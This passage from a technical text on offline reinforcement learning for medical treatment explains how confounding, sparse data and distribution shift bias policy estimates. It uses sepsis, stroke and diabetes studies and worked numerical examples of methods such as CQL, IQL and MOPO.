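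Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the error as the difference between two averages over the hidden factor *u*:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s)$$

The term "do(*a*)" means that someone imposes action *a* regardless of *u*. The first average is over the patients who got the drug, 80 percent of whom were severe, and gives 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 percent. The second is over all patients, half of whom were severe, and gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 percent. A learner whose records include severity can compute the second average directly.

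Adding more patients does not remove the bias from confounding. The drug's true effect is a benefit of 7.5 percentage points, but with 1,000 patients it appears to cause a harm of 15 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 20. With 100,000 patients, the interval narrows to between 14.5 and 15.5, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

Over a series of decisions, the bias can grow very quickly. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect. An unrecorded coin toss determines whether each patient lives, so the true survival rate is 50 percent with or without treatment, but doctors have a faint sense of the result. Suppose that at each step they treat 59 percent of the patients who will live and 41 percent of those who will die, which makes the odds of treatment twice as high in the first group. After one decision, 59 percent of treated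 patients survive. Survival rises to 85 percent among patients treated at all of five decisions, and to 99 percent among those treated at all of 13, the average number per stay in the sepsis study described earlier. If Γ is the ratio of the two groups' odds of treatment and *T* is the number of decisions, the odds that an always-treated patient survives are Γ to the power *T*/2. Evaluation methods that reweight past cases would converge to these wrong figures even with unlimited data.

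Decisions to stop treatment can also mislead. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, point out that doctors withdraw vasopressors from patients who are recovering, but also from dying patients when the aim of care changes to comfort. The sepsis records have no label that separates the two. Ren and Liao trained a model called MedDT to copy doctors' doses, using patients' states, earlier doses and outcomes. They then varied only the lactate values, which rise when tissues are short of oxygen. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises, but MedDT's combined dose of fluid and vasopressor fell by about 15 percent at moderate to high lactate, then rose partway back at the extremes. A model trained with offline reinforcement learning, without earlier doses among its inputs, raised its dose by about 10 percent.

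MedDT nevertheless did better on both of the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the doctors' doses, and its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao attribute its behaviour to comfort care. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two models differ in how they were trained as well as in their inputs, and Ren and Liao didn't identify the patients who had moved to comfort care. The usual measures missed the problem whether or not the explanation is right.

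### When the reward carries the confounding

Because of the reward-embedded confounding described earlier, severity can distort an estimate even when it is recorded. Rhee tested for this in 44,894 patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Twenty large South Korean hospitals had treated them since April 2018. The study covered two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, and six options made up of clot-preventing drugs and statins. The outcome was disability three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

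The standard reward was the negative of the disability score divided by six, with a further penalty for death, a bonus for near-complete recovery and a small term for early change in stroke severity. A variant subtracted another 0.2 if the patient clearly worsened within 72 hours. Rhee then tried to remove the effect of prognosis by *residualising* the reward. A model predicted each patient's disability score from 743 characteristics, none of them a treatment, and the new reward counted only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 therefore produces a higher reward than one with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2. For each reward, Rhee trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and used FQE to compare it with the doctors' decisions.

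| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 | 4.70 |
| Standard, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 | 18.37 |
| Prognosis removed from final disability | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 | 0.132 | 3.50 |
| Prognosis removed from disability and early worsening | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 | 2.65 |
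| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 | 0.001 | 11.44 |
| Disability after one year, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 | 0.843 | – |

The one-year rows cover the 35,744 patients with a year of follow-up. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so the gain of +0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. Rhee takes a whole point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The result was highly statistically significant, but the gain would have been far too small to matter to patients even if it had been real.

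The original difference of +0.0101 probably wasn't real. A forecast made from patients' initial characteristics is the same whichever policy treats them, so subtracting it changes every policy's average by the same amount. If the evaluation were exact, the difference between two policies would stay the same. Here it shrank to +0.0025, which suggests that the original evaluation had not fully separated patients' prognosis from the effect of their treatment. The smaller figure may also be wrong.

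The three-month comparison is also flawed because the residualised reward does more than adjust for prognosis. It also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for recovery. In the one-year comparison, the final rewards differ only in what Rhee subtracts from the disability score, and the gain disappears there too. In an analysis of statins alone, without reinforcement learning, the same adjustment removed 75 percent of the apparent benefit.

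### Why the E-value gave no warning

An *E-value* is the strength that a hidden confounder would need in order to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the severity example, treated patients die 33/18 = 1.83 times as often as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of 3.07. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 3.07 times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by 3.07. Severity was more than strong enough to do this, since it was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk by five to eight. Rhee's E-value of 18.37 would require an extraordinarily strong hidden factor.

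Rhee explains that the E-value covers factors missing from the records, whereas baseline severity was recorded and affected the estimate through the reward. The way Rhee calculated the E-value gives a second explanation. A difference in policy value isn't a risk ratio, so Rhee created one by raising *e* to the power of the gain divided by its standard error. Even a tiny gain therefore gets a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough. Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and shows that the same gain yields an E-value of 18.37, 35.79 or 302.43, depending on how many of the repeated estimates count as independent. Adding more patients would raise it further, even if the confounding stayed the same. An E-value calculated this way is therefore weak evidence even against ordinary hidden confounding.

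Residualising also removes part of any real benefit from statins. Patients' characteristics predict who gets a statin, so a forecast based on them includes some of that benefit, and subtracting the forecast removes it. When Rhee added treatment effects of known size to simulated outcomes, residualising removed 24 to 26 percent of them. A more cautious calculation put the loss at 27 percent, assuming the treatment helps all patients equally. Correcting for that loss raises +0.0033 to +0.0045, still under 3 percent of a point on the disability scale. But if all of the original +0.0069 had been real, the same loss would have left +0.0050, well inside the interval around +0.0033, so the study is stronger evidence against a gain of useful size than against any gain at all.

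It is also a poor test of offline reinforcement learning in general. Of the features in the state, 98.3 percent were the same at both decisions, and the only clinical measurement that could change was missing for about 80 percent of patients, so the problem was barely sequential. The specialist hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The analysis left out about 4,900 patients who had no recorded three-month outcome, and their strokes had been more severe on average. Rhee first tried five types of algorithm but used only one in the full comparison of rewards.

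### Comparing treated and untreated patients

Epidemiologists routinely check *covariate balance*, which doesn't require outcomes. They first estimate the *propensity score*, the probability that a patient with a given record would get the treatment they actually got, and then weight each patient by the inverse of that probability. In the severity example, if severity is recorded, the 400 treated severe patients count 1.25 times each and the 100 treated mild patients count five times each, so both groups become 500. The untreated patients also become 500 severe and 500 mild. The treated and untreated groups now match on severity, and their weighted mortality is correct, at 22.5 percent with the drug and 30 percent without it. If the weighted groups still differed in severity, there would be something wrong with the propensity scores.

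Spear and colleagues applied this to the usual sepsis data, with 25 actions and up to 18 four-hour steps. The team built its own model of how doctors chose treatments because comparable earlier studies had none. In patients held back for testing, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps, and even then the differences exceeded the usual cut-off for acceptability. When the team counted only fluids as treatment, which cut the actions to five, the improvement lasted four steps.

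The failure may mean that existing sepsis studies are biased, because the records lack something that guided the doctors or because the model of the doctors' choices is poor. It may instead mean that the check is too noisy to use over so many steps. After three decisions there are 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 possible treatment sequences, nearly as many as there are patients in most versions of the table. Each weight is one divided by a product of probabilities, and some of the resulting numbers were too large for the computer to store. Spear and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, but they conclude that nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust in either case.

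The measure may add to the imbalance because it compares patients' states at a given step after different sequences of earlier treatment. If vasopressors work, patients who received them in the first two steps should have higher blood pressure at the third, and correct weighting would not remove that difference. A fairer check would compare patients who had received the same treatment up to each decision.

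Two standard ways of handling extreme weights are misleading here. Clipping caps the weights, and the Hájek method divides them by their average. Both seemed to restore balance over the whole stay, but Spear and colleagues show that over many steps nearly every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally again and the comparison is effectively unweighted. The Hájek method has the same result because so few patients share a sequence. Good balance at step 15 after clipping is therefore not evidence that the weighting worked.

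Even without clipping, good balance shows only that the groups match on what the chart contains. In the severity example, if severity is missing from the chart, treated and untreated patients could match perfectly on age, sex and every laboratory result, and the learner would still withhold a useful drug.

### Planning the analysis as a trial

*Target trial emulation* is a method for avoiding confounding caused by carelessness about who enters the comparison and when. Before analysing the data, researchers write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, when follow-up starts, which treatment strategies are compared, and what counts as the outcome. They then select and arrange the records to imitate that trial as closely as possible. For sepsis, researchers might start follow-up when blood pressure first falls below a set level, and compare starting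 vasopressors within an hour with giving fluid first.

This requires a precise definition of each treatment, which helps with consistency, and a start time before the treatment, which keeps later measurements out of the state. Spear and colleagues report that research on sepsis treatment and on taking patients off ventilators, two popular subjects for offline reinforcement learning, had not used the framework. But the framework doesn't randomize treatment, so the comparison still depends on exchangeability, and a hidden difference in severity would remain even under the most careful protocol.

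### Bounds on what a hidden factor could do

Another approach assumes that a hidden factor exists, limits how strongly it could have influenced treatment, and calculates its worst possible effect. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) sets this limit with a number, Γ. A patient's odds of treatment, given the hidden factor, can differ by at most a factor of Γ from the odds among all patients with the same record.

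The calculation is short for a single decision. In the severity example, half the patients got the drug, so each treated patient represents two people on average. A hidden factor of strength Γ lets this weight vary between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. To get the lower and upper bounds, we give the patients who died the smallest and largest weights that keep the total for all treated patients at 1,000 people.

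| Γ | Mortality if everyone gets the drug | Mortality if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 33.0% | 18.0% |
| 1.5 | 27.5% to 41.3% | 15.0% to 22.5% |
| 2 | 24.8% to 49.5% | 13.5% to 27.0% |
| 4 | 20.6% to 58.1% | 11.3% to 45.0% |

The records favor withholding the drug only while Γ is below about 1.83, where the two ranges meet. Above that, they can't show which option is better. The real odds of treatment were 4 to 1 for a severe patient and even for patients overall, so the true Γ is 4. The ranges in the last row contain the true mortalities of 22.5 and 30 percent. A builder would not know the true Γ and would have to ask the doctors whether anything missing from the chart could have nearly doubled the odds of treatment, and on most wards the answer is surely yes.

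Papers define Γ differently. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients with the same record, rather than comparing one patient to the average. By their definition, the severity example has a Γ of 16, so a value that is reassuring in one paper may be alarming in another.

Over many decisions, the bounds become uselessly wide without a restriction on the hidden factor. Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects only one decision, at a known point. In their example, an undiagnosed heart condition might delay the first choice about antibiotics, but staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In a sepsis simulator built to fit this assumption, their bounds still separated the better of two policies from the worse up to a Γ of 5.6, whereas a cruder method could no longer do so at 1.75. Beyond about ten steps, the researchers found too few comparable cases for reliable estimates.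 The assumption suits a decision that a senior doctor makes once, but not vasopressor doses that staff adjust for days while watching the patient.

Kallus and Zhou allow hidden factors at every decision, provided that past actions don't influence them. These could include a patient's income or attitude to risk, or a factor drawn at random each time, but not hidden severity, which treatment is meant to change. Their method gives the tightest bounds the data permit on a policy's long-run average reward, and they demonstrated it on a small artificial grid world.

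### Instruments and proxies

Bounds accept that the hidden factor stays hidden. With the right extra variable, researchers can sometimes get a single estimate instead.

An *instrument* is something that changes which treatment people get but has no other connection with their outcome. A lottery is the ideal case. In observational records, researchers often use local habits, since similar patients may get different drugs depending on where the ambulance takes them. Rhee used each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as the instrument in a study of 6,458 stroke patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The rate predicted treatment very well, but in 10 of 28 checks, patients' characteristics varied with it. Hospitals that prescribed more therefore probably differed in other ways that affected recovery, and Rhee rejected the result. A policy for a series of decisions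 would need an instrument that shifts each decision separately, which a hospital's general habits can't do.

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden factor. Suppose the invented hospital's charts omit severity but include a nurse's note marking each patient as worrying or not, and the note is correct for 80 percent of severe patients and 80 percent of mild ones. Treating the note as severity removes only part of the bias. Estimated mortality becomes 30.2 percent with the drug and 21.2 percent without it, so the learner still withholds the drug.

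The note is much more useful if we know how often it is wrong. It marks 340 of the 500 treated patients as worrying. If *n* of the 500 are severe, then 0.8*n* + 0.2(500 − *n*) = 340, which gives *n* = 400, the true number. Among the 165 treated patients who died, the note marks 129 as worrying, and the same calculation with these totals gives 160 severe deaths. Mortality among severe treated patients is therefore 160/400, or 40 percent, which is exactly the true rate, even though the records don't include severity.

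In practice nobody knows the 80 percent figure. Proxy methods therefore work out the relationship from the data, using at least one more variable whose errors are unrelated to the note's. The note's accuracy must not depend on the treatment or on whether the patient later died. The note also has to carry enough information. If it were right only half the time, *n* would drop out of the equation, leaving nothing to solve. The general form of this requirement is called *completeness*. Because it concerns a variable that nobody recorded, researchers have to argue for it from medical knowledge.

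### Combining records from several places

An estimate that is correct for one hospital may be wrong for another. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) addresses this problem and unmeasured confounding together by taking different parts of the answer from different datasets.

For example, a hospital wants to know what share of its patients would survive on a drug. Hospital A's patients respond to the drug as this hospital's would, with 80 percent surviving ordinary infections and 50 percent surviving resistant ones, but Hospital A has an unusual mix of infections. Hospital B has the same mix as this hospital, with 30 percent resistant, but treats patients differently afterwards. Combining A's survival rates with B's mix gives an estimated survival rate of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 percent, which neither A's nor B's records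 could provide alone.

When hidden factors also influenced treatment, Liao and colleagues add instruments and proxies, including *negative controls*, which are variables the treatment can't affect. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case value, given the remaining statistical uncertainty. For the simplest setting, one decision with linear models, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

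Those guarantees hold only if someone has correctly identified which parts of each dataset match the target hospital. In the example, someone must know before the target hospital has used the policy on anyone that its patients would respond to the drug as A's do. The method also needs valid instruments or proxies, completeness, and datasets that happen to fill each other's gaps. For a series of decisions, the algorithm also assumes that patients' states change according to bell-shaped distributions and that the relationships are linear. Liao and colleagues support the method with numerical experiments, but these test the mathematics, not whether real hospitals can meet the conditions.

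## Learning a policy when many actions were rarely tried

Even if the data contain no errors and no unrecorded factor influenced the doctors' decisions, a learning algorithm can recommend a drug just because four patients happened to survive on it. This happens when the new policy chooses treatments that doctors rarely used. It is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a policy was learned from and the cases it is applied to.

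### Two kinds of distribution shift

A policy can cause distribution shift even if the hospital and its patients stay the same. If it recommends a dose that doctors rarely gave, the estimated value of that dose is based on few records, and patients who receive it may enter conditions that rarely appear in the records. Analysts can identify where these problems are likely by counting how often doctors chose the recommended action for similar patients.

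Distribution shift can also come from a change of place or time. If a hospital in another country used a policy learned from MIMIC-III today, its patients, staff and drugs would differ from those in the data, which cover Boston patients up to 2012. Counting the old records cannot detect this kind of shift. Suppose 80 percent of 900 past patients survived on an antibiotic, and resistant bacteria have since cut that to 60 percent. The estimate from the old records would still be 80 percent, and it would look precise because it is based on 900 cases. Detecting the error requires new outcomes or outside knowledge of what has changed.

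The methods in this section all judge how familiar an action is by comparing it with the historical data. They can therefore limit the distribution shift that a policy causes, but they don't protect against shift caused by using the policy in a different place or time.

### How the maximum selects errors

Suppose doctors chose among five drugs for patients in the same state. They gave one drug to 900 patients and each of the other four to only four patients. The true survival rate is 80 percent on every drug. The common drug's recorded survival will be close to 80 percent, but the rare drugs' records depend heavily on luck. All four patients on a particular rare drug survive with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The chance that at least one of the four rare drugs has a perfect record is:

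$$1-(1-0.8^4)^4 \approx 0.88$$

88 percent of the time, at least one of the four rare drugs has a recorded survival rate of 100 percent, and the learner chooses it over the common drug. Each drug's recorded rate is an unbiased estimate of its true survival rate, but the highest of several estimates is biased upwards. The highest recorded rate among the four rare drugs is 97 percent on average.

In this example the mistake causes no extra deaths, but the learner overestimates survival by about 20 patients per 100. If the rare drugs were worse, with a true survival rate of 60 percent, there would still be a 43 percent chance that at least one of them had a perfect record, in which case the learner would recommend a drug that doubles the death rate.

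The Bellman update then carries the error back to earlier decisions. Suppose morning treatment A leads to the state with the five drugs, while treatment B leads to a state where doctors have tried every drug hundreds of times and the best gives 85 percent survival. The learner estimates A's value at 1.00 and B's at 0.85, so it recommends A, whose true value is 0.80. Doctors may have given A to thousands of patients, and the data are sparse only at the later step, so counting the morning cases would not reveal the problem.

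A regression's estimates for actions that no doctor took can mislead the learner in the same way, even when the records contain no lucky patients. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error* and show that the error in an action's value has two parts, one from misjudging what follows the action and one inherited from the values of later states. An offline learner can't correct an overestimate by trying the action and seeing a poor result, as an online learner would.

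Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, a standard learning method for actions that vary continuously. In one experiment, two learners used the same algorithm and identical data, which one of them had collected by controlling the robot. The other did much worse in every run. In another experiment, the learner had a million steps from a trained expert, but its value estimates grew out of control and it failed to learn. The large number of good decisions in the data did not prevent this failure, because the data contained little about what happens after bad ones.

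### Subtracting for uncertainty

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers an action's estimated value more when the data support it less. A simple version subtracts 1/√n, where n is the number of cases in which the action was tried. If the estimated value is a survival rate, its standard error is at most half that amount, so this subtracts at least two standard errors.

| Drug | Patients | Recorded survival | Amount subtracted | Lowered value |
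|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 0.80 | 0.033 | 0.767 |
| Rare, no deaths | 4 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rare, one death | 4 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The learner now recommends the common drug instead. To overtake it, a rare drug would need 19 survivors out of 19 patients, and a drug with a true survival rate of 80 percent has a 1.4 percent chance of that.

The drawback of this approach is that it also rejects good drugs that were rarely tried. A drug with a true survival rate of 95 percent can't be chosen on the basis of four cases, even if all four patients survived. If its recorded survival rate were also exactly 95 percent, it would still need 30 patients to be chosen.

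Counting how often each action was tried works with five drugs and one state, but not when the state is described by 47 measurements, as in the usual sepsis dataset. The main algorithms differ in what they use instead of a count.

### What the algorithms do instead of counting

*Batch-constrained Q-learning*, or BCQ, restricts the maximum to actions found in the data. In its simplest form, with a table of states, the target for each update is:

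$$r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}}Q(s',a')$$

Here 𝓑 is the file of past cases. The rule stops the learner from using invented values for untried actions, but it admits any action that appears at least once. All four rare drugs qualify, so the rule changes nothing in the example. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a policy learned under the rule matches or beats the behaviour policy when the same action in the same state always has the same result. One try is then enough to know an action's effect, but it is never enough with patients.

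When there are too many states for a table, BCQ trains a model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It imitates the data if it makes one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version for a fixed list of actions, which did better on Atari games than the earlier methods it was compared with. This version can exclude any action that doctors chose much less often than the most common one. Almost any such cut-off would remove the rare drugs, since doctors chose each of them 0.4 percent as often as the common drug. The method assumes that the model of doctors' choices is accurate and that the best action isn't among those it excludes.

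*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, keeps every action available but changes the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the Q-values that minimise:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

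Here 𝓓 is the dataset of past cases, μ is the policy being judged, and the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first average pushes down the values of actions the policy would choose, and the second pushes up the values of actions doctors chose. The squared term keeps the values close to the targets computed from the records, and α sets the strength of the pessimism.

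For a single decision, the solution is simple enough to write out:

$$Q(a)=\bar r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

Here r̄ is the recorded average reward and π_β is the share of patients to whom doctors gave the drug. Doctors gave each rare drug to 4 of 916 patients, so the ratio is 229 for a policy that always gives one particular rare drug. If all four patients given that drug survived and α is 0.001, the policy's estimated survival falls from 1.00 to 0.77, while the estimate for a policy that always gives the common drug stays at 0.80. If α is 0.01, the estimate for the rare-drug policy falls to −1.28, which is impossible for a survival rate. CQL values can therefore rank policies, but they should not be used as forecasts for patients.

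The penalty also depends on the share of patients who got a drug, not on their number. If 400 of 91,600 patients had received the rare drug, the penalty would be the same, even though 400 patients are plenty for a reasonable estimate. Builders with more data should therefore use a smaller α. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as the number of cases grows.

With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is guaranteed to be no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the actions the policy takes, not each action separately. When the policy avoids an action that doctors often chose, the formula adds α to that action's value instead of subtracting from it, so common actions can look better than they are.

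CQL also performs worse when good decisions make up a small part of the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour in data from two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. This fits CQL's formula, which penalises the expert's actions more heavily as they become rarer.

*Implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, never asks for the value of an action outside the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate the value of a state, *V*, by minimising an uneven squared error over the recorded actions:

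$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, *V* is an ordinary average. A higher τ gives more weight to actions that did better than *V*, and as τ approaches 1, *V* approaches the best value among the recorded actions. The Bellman target then uses *V* of the next state, so no maximum over actions is needed.

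This example uses only the 900 patients on the common drug, valued at 0.80, and the four on a rare drug with a perfect record, valued at 1.00. With τ at 0.7, the setting in sample code from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *V* is 0.802, so the rare drug's lucky record barely raises it. With τ at 0.999, *V* is 0.963, and most of the overestimate returns.

IQL learns a policy by imitating the doctors, weighting each recorded action by exp(β(*Q* − *V*)). A larger β favours high-value actions more strongly. At β = 3, the policy gives the lucky drug to 0.8 percent of patients, up from 0.4 percent in the records. At β = 30, it gives the drug to 64 percent. IQL is therefore cautious only at moderate values of β. At those values, the four patients have little influence because they are few, but IQL does not measure how uncertain their average is.

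Kostrikov and colleagues estimate *Q* and *V* separately so that an action doesn't look good just because one patient happened to move into a good state afterwards. But this relies on averaging over similar cases, so it can still overestimate an action if only four similar patients received it and all four were lucky. The method also assumes that the best action is among those in the data.

*Model-based pessimism* works differently. It first learns to predict what happens to a patient after each action, then trains a policy on simulated patients and penalises it for entering situations where the predictions are unreliable. *MOPO* (2020) lowers the reward at every simulated step:

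$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is the estimated uncertainty of the prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, *u* is often the largest standard deviation predicted by any of several neural networks. This standard deviation includes ordinary variation between patients, so the penalty can also be large for a well-studied drug whose effects vary. *MOReL* (2020) instead ends the simulation with a low reward once the uncertainty passes a limit.

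*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, says that both methods give a safe underestimate of a policy's value only if *u* is at least as large as the model's true error. No test on the records can confirm this for actions that nobody has tried. Networks trained on the same records can all make the same error with high confidence. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both methods originally assumed a known reward function. If the reward is survival after discharge, builders must learn how it depends on the patient's last recorded state, which adds another source of error.

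The penalty can also be too strong. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO should in theory improve safely on past decisions, but often fails to perform as well as experts even when the data include expert decisions.

### What the theory guarantees

The basic guarantee takes one line to prove for a single decision. Let *v* be an action's true value, *v̂* its estimate, and *b* a penalty at least as large as the error in that estimate. If the learner chooses the action *â* with the highest value of *v̂* − *b*, then for any other action *a*:

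$$v(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat v(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat v(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;v(a)-2b(a)$$

The outer steps hold because no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty, and the middle step holds because the learner chose *â*. So the chosen action is worse than any other by at most twice that other action's penalty. In the drug example, the learner's choice is at most 0.067 worse than the common drug. Compared with a drug tried four times, the limit is 1.00, which guarantees nothing.

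Similar results hold for a series of decisions. *MOPO* proves that the policy it learns does nearly as well as any policy that keeps to states and actions where the model is accurate. For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues show that as τ approaches 1, the values approach those of the best policy limited to actions in the data, provided the estimates are otherwise exact. These guarantees only require the records to cover one good policy well, so doctors need not have tried every action. The learned policy then does almost as well as that one, but it may do much worse than a better policy that the records don't cover.

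When coverage is poor, no algorithm can do better. Suppose doctors have never used a sixth drug. In one possible world it saves every patient, and in another it saves 60 percent, while the common drug saves 80 percent in both. The two worlds produce identical records, however many patients take the common drug, so any learner must choose the same way in both. Recommending the new drug loses 20 percentage points in the second world, and recommending the common drug loses 20 in the first. Choosing by coin toss loses 10 points on average in each, and no rule has a smaller worst-case loss.

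*MOReL* proves a general result of this type, bounding how far its policy can fall short of the best one and showing that no offline algorithm can have a better bound in the worst case. Long treatments make good coverage harder to get. If a condition arises only after five unusual choices in a row, and doctors make each one 10 percent of the time, about one patient in 100,000 will reach it, but most versions of the sepsis table have fewer than 20,000 patients.

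### When the common action is to do nothing

Medical records often cover the possible actions far less evenly than robot data does. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, studied 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Doctors had 13 options, such as changing a dose or starting a particular type of drug. The most common option accounted for 64 percent of visits and the rarest for 0.01 percent, or about 130 visits. Doctors made no change at 51.2 percent of visits where the patient's long-term blood sugar was above target. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, but the researchers suspect that short consultations and limited expertise explain many of them.

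CQL copied this questionable habit. It stepped up treatment at 37.8 percent of the visits with high blood sugar, slightly less often than the doctors' 40.3 percent. The double deep Q-network, a standard deep learning method without pessimism, stepped up treatment at 97.5 percent of these visits. It agreed with the doctors on only 1.5 percent of all visits, compared with 62.5 percent for CQL, and recommended treatments that had little support in the data.

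Nambiar and colleagues looked for a compromise by resampling the records. In their most aggressive version, all 13 options appeared equally often, which multiplied the rarest option's frequency by 776. CQL then stepped up treatment at 76.1 percent of the visits with high blood sugar, and its agreement with the doctors fell to 41.3 percent. Its estimated value also rose, but that estimate came from reweighting past cases, which is unreliable when a policy often departs from what doctors did.

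Resampling reduces the influence of common habits, but copying a record adds no new evidence. In the drug example, copying each of the four lucky patients 225 times gives 900 records with perfect survival. The penalty based on the count would fall from 0.50 to 0.033, and the learner would choose the lucky drug again. The diabetes results may show this problem. One guideline advised against starting sulphonylureas, a type of diabetes drug, in patients over 70. CQL followed it at 98.7 percent of the relevant visits before resampling and 93.1 percent afterwards, the same as the method without pessimism. Anyone who resamples should calculate the penalty from the original number of patients.

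### Keeping patients in familiar states

CQL discourages unusual actions, but a series of ordinary actions can still bring a patient into an unusual condition. Yan, Shen and colleagues address this in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (NeurIPS 2025) with a "guardian", a classifier that labels each combination of state and treatment as inside or outside the region that the records cover well. Their method looks for the highest-reward policy whose simulated patients rarely leave that region. It also limits how often oxygen saturation falls below 92 percent or urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour, because doctors' past decisions may have been unsafe.

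The team tested several versions on 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis from MIMIC-III. The best version had an estimated mortality of 1.38 percent, 78 percent lower than the 6.32 percent under the doctors' care. The researchers estimated this by simulation, without using the policy to treat any patients. They started with the recorded state of a test patient, let the policy choose a treatment, and predicted the next state from similar patients in the records. They repeated this until the simulated patient died or the simulation reached its time limit.

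The researchers had trained the policy in the same kind of nearest-neighbour simulator. If the simulator overestimates a treatment's benefit, the policy learns to use that treatment, and the evaluation then counts the simulator's error as lives saved. The researchers also say they built the evaluation simulator from the complete dataset, so it wasn't independent of the training patients. The 78 percent figure therefore shows that the policy learned to do well in its simulator, but it is very weak evidence about real deaths.

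Comparing the other versions helps explain the low figure. Adding the guardian to CQL raised its agreement with doctors from 79 to 91 percent, but also raised its estimated mortality from 4.86 to 5.53 percent. The versions with the lowest estimated mortality had all trained in the simulator. The guardian was clearly useful there, since simulator-trained policies without it almost never agreed with doctors and drifted so far from the records that the researchers gave no mortality estimate for them. The guardian kept the policies near the data, but the low mortality estimate could still be wrong.

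Yan and colleagues also report a 51 percent increase in reward. Their reward was 1 divided by the SOFA organ failure score, which makes a fall from 2 to 1 worth six times as much as a fall from 12 to 6. A policy could therefore raise its total reward mainly by helping patients who were nearly well.

The method's policy is proven to be safe and nearly optimal with high probability, but the guarantee is only useful with far more data than the study had. With 13 measurements and two treatments, the error bound grows as *N* × *h*²⁸ shrinks, where *N* is the number of records and *h* is the width over which the model averages similar cases. The study had at most about 378,000 records, so if *h* is 0.5, the product is only 0.0014 and the relevant error term is about 46 at 95 percent confidence. Unless an unknown constant in the bound is tiny, the bound is larger than any possible reward.

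Testing policies on simulated patients not used in training would be an improvement. Some of the same researchers have since built a benchmark for this, described in *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026). It fits separate models to individual patients, because people can respond differently to the same treatment, and tests shared policies on models held back from training. Its methods include CQL and a guarded version of CQL. But its sepsis simulators also come from MIMIC-III, so they can share the errors in those records, and one patient's stay provides very little data for fitting a model.

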